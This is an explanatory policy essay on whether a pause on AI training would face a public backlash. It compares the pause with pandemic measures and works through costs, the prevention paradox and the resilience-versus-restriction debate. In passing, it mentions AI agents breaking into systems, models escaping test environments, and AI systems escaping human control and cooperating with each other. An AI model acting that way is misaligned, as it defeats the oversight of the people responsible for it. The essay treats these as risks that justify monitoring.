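No government has paused AI training, so any forecast of how the public would react has to be based on measures that resemble a pause in some respects. The table compares six such measures with the pauses that campaigners and legislators have proposed.

| Measure | Who faced the restriction | When costs came | How visible the danger was | Who argued for it | How long it lasted, and any stated end | Reaction |
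|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stay-at-home orders, 2020 | Nearly everyone | At once | Deaths within weeks, at first mostly in a few regions | Health officials and governors | Weeks to months, as governors extended the first end dates | Protests within a month, then a lasting party split |
| Swiss COVID certificate, 2021 | People without a vaccination, recovery or test | At once | Deaths throughout the country | The federal government | Months, under a law with an expiry date | 62% voted to keep the law |
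| Canada's quarantine rule for truckers, 2022 | A small group of unvaccinated drivers | At once | Less alarming once Omicron had spread | The federal government | January to October, with no stated end | A three-week occupation of Ottawa |
| Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023 | Everyone in Italy who used it | At once | Hardly visible | The data protection authority | Four weeks, with published conditions | Complaints and workarounds |
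| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Users of one model | At once | Hardly visible | The US Commerce Department | 18 days, with no stated end | Objections, mainly from the company |
| Ohio data center limits, 2026 | Developers | Mostly later, as lost jobs and tax revenue | Bills, noise and building sites | Residents | Indefinite | Large majorities in favor |
| Proposed pause on AI training | A few AI companies | At once for shareholders, later for most others | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe | AI researchers and some legislators | Six months in the 2023 letter, open-ended in the Sanders-Casar bill | Unknown |

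The number of people a measure restricts is a poor guide to the reaction. Canada's rule applied to a small group of drivers and led to an occupation of the capital, while the Swiss certificate affected daily life across the country and survived a national vote. Whether a measure has a stated endpoint is also a poor guide, since the Ohio limits have none and passed easily.

In both of the clearest backlashes, a politician with a national following sided with the protesters. A large party also backed the Swiss opponents, but most Swiss voters support other parties. Six cases are too few to separate these influences, and an AI pause would share features with different cases. It would restrict a few companies, as the data center limits do, but the demand for it comes largely from experts, as the demand for lockdowns did.

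### The argument that a pause would be another lockdown

The case for expecting a backlash has three premises:

1. The pandemic backlash came from costly precautions that governments took on the authority of experts.
2. An AI pause would be a policy of the same kind.
3. People still resent the pandemic measures, and they carry that resentment over to AI.

Cost and expert authority were probably not enough to cause the pandemic backlash. The Danish and Swiss governments also took costly precautions on expert advice, and majorities in both countries kept supporting them, while Americans fought over masks, which cost almost nothing. Still, pandemic fatigue produced discontent in all eight countries where researchers measured it. It is more plausible that costly precautions create discontent, which a party leader can then turn into a backlash. That is little comfort to supporters of a pause,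 because President Trump already opposes even a slowdown.

A test from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan can help show whether a pause is the same kind of policy as the COVID-19 restrictions. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Stay-at-home orders did all three, since governors used emergency powers to confine healthy people.

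A pause passed by Congress would also act on anticipated harm, but it would go through the normal process. A pause that a president ordered under an old statute would look much more like a lockdown. Whether a pause would restrict the wrong people depends on the danger. The developer is the obvious party to restrict if the worry is that the model itself will escape control, but not if the worry is that criminals will misuse it, because then the developer is not the one doing the harm.

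The resentment has lasted, at least among Republicans, and some conservatives also apply it to AI. Gary Bauer's column in The Patriot Post compared the alarm over AI to COVID, and its summary line calls for "a pause on the AI panic". But other conservatives came out of the pandemic distrusting technology companies, and more than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Resentment of lockdowns therefore adds support to both sides of the AI debate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so this is the least certain part of the argument.

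### The argument that most people would hardly notice

Some supporters of a pause answer that lockdowns are the wrong comparison:

1. Lockdowns provoked a backlash because they disrupted most people's lives.
2. Halting AI research would disrupt hardly anyone's life.
3. Without that disruption, a pause would remain an abstract political question that people argue about but do not organize against.

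The Canadian convoy is the best counterexample to the idea that only rules that disrupt many people cause a backlash. But the protesters had already lived through two years of other restrictions. An AI pause would have no such history, unless people treated it as a continuation of the pandemic restrictions.

The claim that abstract questions stay harmless is weaker, because voters can judge a data center for themselves but not a training run. They would therefore rely more on party leaders when deciding what to think of a pause. Even supporters of this argument expect both sides to exaggerate what a pause would do.

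Most of the dispute is about whether a pause would disrupt ordinary life. One serious disruption would be delayed medicines. Researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, so the loss would be the treatments that better models would have found sooner. Nobody could identify those treatments, but people who now have incurable diseases can testify before Congress that they are running out of time. The people a pause might save from a catastrophe cannot do the same, because they cannot know who they are.

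In Britain, hopes for better health care are linked to hopes for economic growth. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* reports plans to expand AI use in the National Health Service and quotes a former government adviser on Britain's AI-led growth strategy: "There is no plan B". A British government that joined a pause would have to explain what would replace the growth it had promised.

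Falling behind China is a different kind of loss, because people can feel it without losing a job or a service. Opponents can use it to present a restriction on a few companies as a sacrifice by the whole country. Trump said of Amodei's proposal to slow down that "the only one that is happy about it is China". NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also rejected the proposal and accused its supporters of fearmongering. That leaves American supporters of a pause without a partner. Lockdowns did not raise this problem, because people did not think a country that stayed open would gain power over one that closed. Unless China joins a pause that inspectors can check, rivalry with China is probably the objection most likely to move people who have nothing personal at stake.

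### Cost incidence and a worked illustration

How people react to a cost depends on who pays it as well as how large it is. A $10 tax on each of roughly 130 million American households would raise $1.3 billion, and few people would march against it. Nearly everyone in a town of 20,000 would march if the town had to pay the same sum, which comes to $65,000 per person.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of a pause's cost. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI investment will equal 1.9% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026. The calculation assumes, for illustration only, that a pause would halve that investment for a year.

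Part of the lost spending would have gone abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending on data centers and their equipment. Buying less from foreign suppliers does not reduce American output, so only the remaining quarter would directly reduce GDP. The dollar amounts below assume a GDP of about $33.6 trillion, which Furman's figures imply.

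| Step | Share of US GDP | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 | 1.9% | $640 billion |
| Investment lost if a pause halves it | 0.95% | $320 billion |
| Direct loss of American output, if imports make up 75% of the lost investment | 0.24% | $80 billion |

Goldman and Furman may define AI investment differently, so the last row is rough. Even so, the loss is far smaller than in spring 2020, when US output was about 9% lower than at the end of 2019. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April of that year. The Journal report includes a LinkedIn estimate that 750,000 new American jobs between 2023 and September 2026 were tied to AI. Losing all of them would equal about a thirtieth of the job cuts in those two months of 2020.

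This comparison makes the pause look too mild, though, because the stay-at-home orders caused only part of the 2020 collapse. Goolsbee and Syverson attributed about 12% of the fall in visits to businesses to legal restrictions. If the same share applied to output, which is a crude assumption, the orders reduced GDP by about 1.1% for a few months. That is close to the 0.95% in the illustration before accounting for imports. The orders may therefore have had only a modest economic effect, but they still provoked a backlash, partly because people also blamed them for the rest of the collapse.

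The calculation leaves out the stock market, which may matter more than the lost investment. NDTV reports that S&P 500 companies have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, most of it at companies whose prospects depend on AI. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. If a pause wiped out a third of the gain, or $11 trillion, spending would fall by about $300 billion by that estimate, or 0.9% of GDP. That is nearly four times the direct loss in the last row of the table, though some of that spending would also have gone on imports.

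Economists who have modeled a reversal of the boom mostly do not expect it to cause a recession by itself. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that ending the data center boom and erasing the AI stock gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics is gloomier, estimating in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn a half-point boost to growth into a half-point drag. He calls this a sharp slowdown but not a recession.

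Debt could make the damage worse than in these models. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) cites an estimate that major AI companies issued about $320 billion in bonds in 2026. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has warned of up to $2 trillion in loan losses if companies keep borrowing as he expects and the boom collapses in about two years, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*. By this logic, a sudden pause would cost more the longer a government waits.

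The calculation also omits some gains from a pause. Furman points out that the AI boom has pushed up interest rates, which holds back housing, so a pause should make mortgages slightly cheaper. Home buyers would hardly notice the difference, and few would attribute it to the pause. The calculation leaves out both the value of avoiding any catastrophe and the productivity that better models would have brought.

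Investment could fall by less than half, because companies would still need computers to run the models they already sell. It could also fall by much more if investors decided the pause would last. The technology critic Ed Zitron told the BBC that a slowdown "could burst the bubble".

Shareholders would be the first to notice they had lost money, and they could date their losses to the day a pause was announced. NDTV says the September debate already helped end a tentative recovery in semiconductor shares, which were 19% below their June peak. Wealthier Americans own most of the shares, but many other people have retirement savings in them.

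Construction workers would feel the loss later, as projects finished and no new ones began. The largest sites employ thousands of them for years. In some places, people with no connection to the industry would also lose out. According to the Hindustan Times report, tax revenue linked to Meta paid for $50,000 bonuses for public school teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana. A teacher who lost such a bonus would know why, and she would be a far more sympathetic opponent of a pause than a technology company. Her case would persuade people who had lost nothing.

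### The prevention paradox

If a pause worked, people would see its downsides add up every month but would see no benefit. When no disaster happened, they would learn very little about whether the danger had been real.

Suppose a voter thinks it is equally likely that advanced AI is dangerous and that it is not. If it is dangerous, she puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next two years at 20% without a pause and 5% with one. If it is not dangerous, the chance is zero. After two quiet years with a pause, the probability she should give to the danger is:

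(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49

She began at 50%, so she has almost no reason to change her mind. Two quiet years without a pause would be somewhat better evidence of safety and should lower her estimate to 44%. Opponents of the pause could still truthfully say that experts had predicted disaster and nothing had happened, which would sound like a much stronger argument than it is.

The paradox was milder during the pandemic because the precautions only partly worked. People kept dying, and Americans had seen overflowing hospitals in Italy before most states closed anything. In the eight-country surveys, people found the same rules less tiring when daily deaths were higher. Researchers could also compare places with strict and loose rules, though they still disagree about the results.

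An AI pause may offer no such comparison. If every leading country paused, no country would be left to show what happens without a pause. If the United States paused alone, other countries might still be years away from a dangerous level of capability. In the meantime they would announce new products and perhaps new drugs, which would make the pause look pointless even if the danger was real. And if the danger was that AI could kill everyone, a country that didn't pause could show this only through a disaster that also reached the countries that did.

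There are partial ways around this. The world has restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer since the late 1980s, and scientists could see that the restrictions were working by measuring the ozone layer itself, without waiting for data on skin cancer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regular count of how often models break out of test environments or enter systems without permission, which a government could publish throughout a pause. But the count would cover only existing models, and opponents could reasonably doubt that it was good evidence about models nobody had yet trained.

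Supporters of a pause disagree about what the paradox implies for timing. Some want to wait until the danger is close, because they fear that an early pause would use up the public's patience. Others think a first pause would make a second one easier, because governments would have learned how to monitor training and people who now feel powerless over AI would have seen that they are not. State legislatures in the US cut officials' emergency powers after COVID, which supports the case for waiting. But waiting assumes that governments can tell when the danger is close and can then act within weeks. The order on Claude Fable 5 shows that the US government can act quickly against one company, but it doesn't show that the government could arrange a lasting halt across several countries.

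### Ways to make a pause last

A fixed end date should reduce a backlash somewhat. Germans were less willing to accept a hypothetical lockdown the longer it was to last, and many Americans remember that "15 days" turned into months. An end date would also address some opponents' fear, based on nuclear power, that an agency whose only task is to prevent accidents will never have a reason to approve anything. But if AI were still unsafe on that date, the government would have to let the pause lapse or break its promise. Requiring Congress to vote on any extension would be the best compromise, because legislators would have to argue for the pause again and put their names to it. It would also give opponents a regular opportunity to end the pause.

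Published triggers would tie the pause to the danger instead of to set dates. A law could name the test results that start a pause and the safeguards that end it. Italy's data protection authority did something similar when it listed its conditions for ChatGPT, and OpenAI met them within weeks. But those conditions were concrete, such as adding an age check, whereas researchers have not agreed on a test that would show a frontier model to be safe. Even the milder proposals are vague. Zitron complained that nobody had given "a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means". A trigger for starting a pause, such as a model escaping its test environment, would be much easier to write than one for ending it, and a law with only a starting trigger would make the pause open-ended.

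Compensation works best where a government can identify the people who lose. The Swiss COVID law combined restrictions with financial aid, which probably won it some votes. For an AI pause, the obvious recipients would be laid-off construction workers and towns that had counted on the tax revenue. In the illustration above, the direct loss to American output was about $80 billion, and only part of that would have been wages, so the government could afford to replace much of the lost wages for a year. Compensating shareholders would be far more expensive and politically dangerous. The Wall Street bailouts angered many Americans, and Ron DeSantis has already warned that AI companies may expect a bailout. No payment would satisfy people who opposed the pause because they feared China would pull ahead or hoped AI would help find a treatment for a sick relative.

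Support from both parties would do the most to protect a pause from a backlash, but it is also the hardest protection to keep. Americans agreed across party lines in March 2020, and that agreement broke down within weeks. By September 2026, national figures were already divided on AI. Business Standard reports that Barack Obama urged Democrats to draw up an agenda for governing it, while Trump dismissed warnings about it. The testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal and the kill switch bill from Lieu and Moran have sponsors in both parties, but neither would impose a pause. The Sanders-Casar bill would, but it has no Republican lead sponsor. Republican legislators who voted for a pause would find it awkward to campaign against it later, although Governor Abbott's reversal on data centers shows that politicians can change sides under pressure.

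Admitting uncertainty would protect supporters of a pause from the charge of false certainty that damaged health officials, because an official who gives a 10% chance of disaster isn't proved wrong when none comes. It could also make a pause harder to pass, because opponents would quote the 90% chance of no disaster. It would probably still be worthwhile for a measure that needs to last, since voters who had accepted the pause as insurance would be less likely to feel cheated if a year passed without a disaster. But it would also invite people to ask why the government should restrict anyone because of a danger it admits may not exist.

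### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think that question has no good answer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They offer a small piece of evidence that this matters politically. Scholars joined companies in opposing California's AI safety bill, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars mainly objected that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

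They mainly oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licenses, export controls and bans on publishing models for anyone to download. They think a government that relied on these limits would have to keep extending them and making them harsher. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. In their view, adversaries can match the leading models within months, and one leak or technical advance could undo the whole effort.

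They would rather invest in resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". For cyberattacks, this means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI, so they would not be wasted if the warnings about AI turned out to be wrong.

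Resilience is a good answer to the prevention paradox. A hospital with better computer security benefits every year, whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The costs fall mostly on taxpayers in general, so no obvious group would organize against them. But the same features make resilience easy to neglect, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in it. It requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and the federal government is not good at either. Restricting AI companies is quicker, and people find it satisfying because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. Resilience might avoid a backlash but still fail because too few people cared enough to fund it.

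The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to surpass humans within about a decade, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One of its objections is that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to treat the danger as zero. It cites a March 3, 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One camp extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that the worst scenarios rarely happen and doubted that the virus would spread as fast elsewhere. The second camp's approach is usually reliable, but here it would have led governments to wait too long.

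The example is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore risks that nobody can calculate, but it is less useful as a guide to public opinion. Within weeks, everyone could see that the growth in cases had been a good predictor, whereas people who act early on AI might never get that kind of confirmation. The pandemic also shows that people who are right about a danger can still face a backlash over how they respond to it.

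The group's other objection is that resilience assumes defenders can use AI to protect themselves against attackers. That assumption fails if the defenders' own systems are not under human control, and the two sides' systems might even cooperate with each other. Better passwords and DNA screening would be of little use against an adversary far more capable than any human. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will reach that point in the way the group expects, so the disagreement is mostly about the technology, and evidence about public tolerance cannot settle it. If they are right, a pause would risk a backlash for little benefit, but if the AI Futures Project is right, resilience would fail even though the public would tolerate it.

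The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both call for independent audits, whistleblower protections, and public reporting by developers on the safety of their systems. They also want governments to hire more people who understand the technology. These measures take almost nothing away from the public and would hardly slow AI down, so they are unlikely to provoke a backlash beyond the industry. They would also create a public record of what AI systems had done and how well safeguards had worked, which a government would later need to justify imposing or ending a pause.
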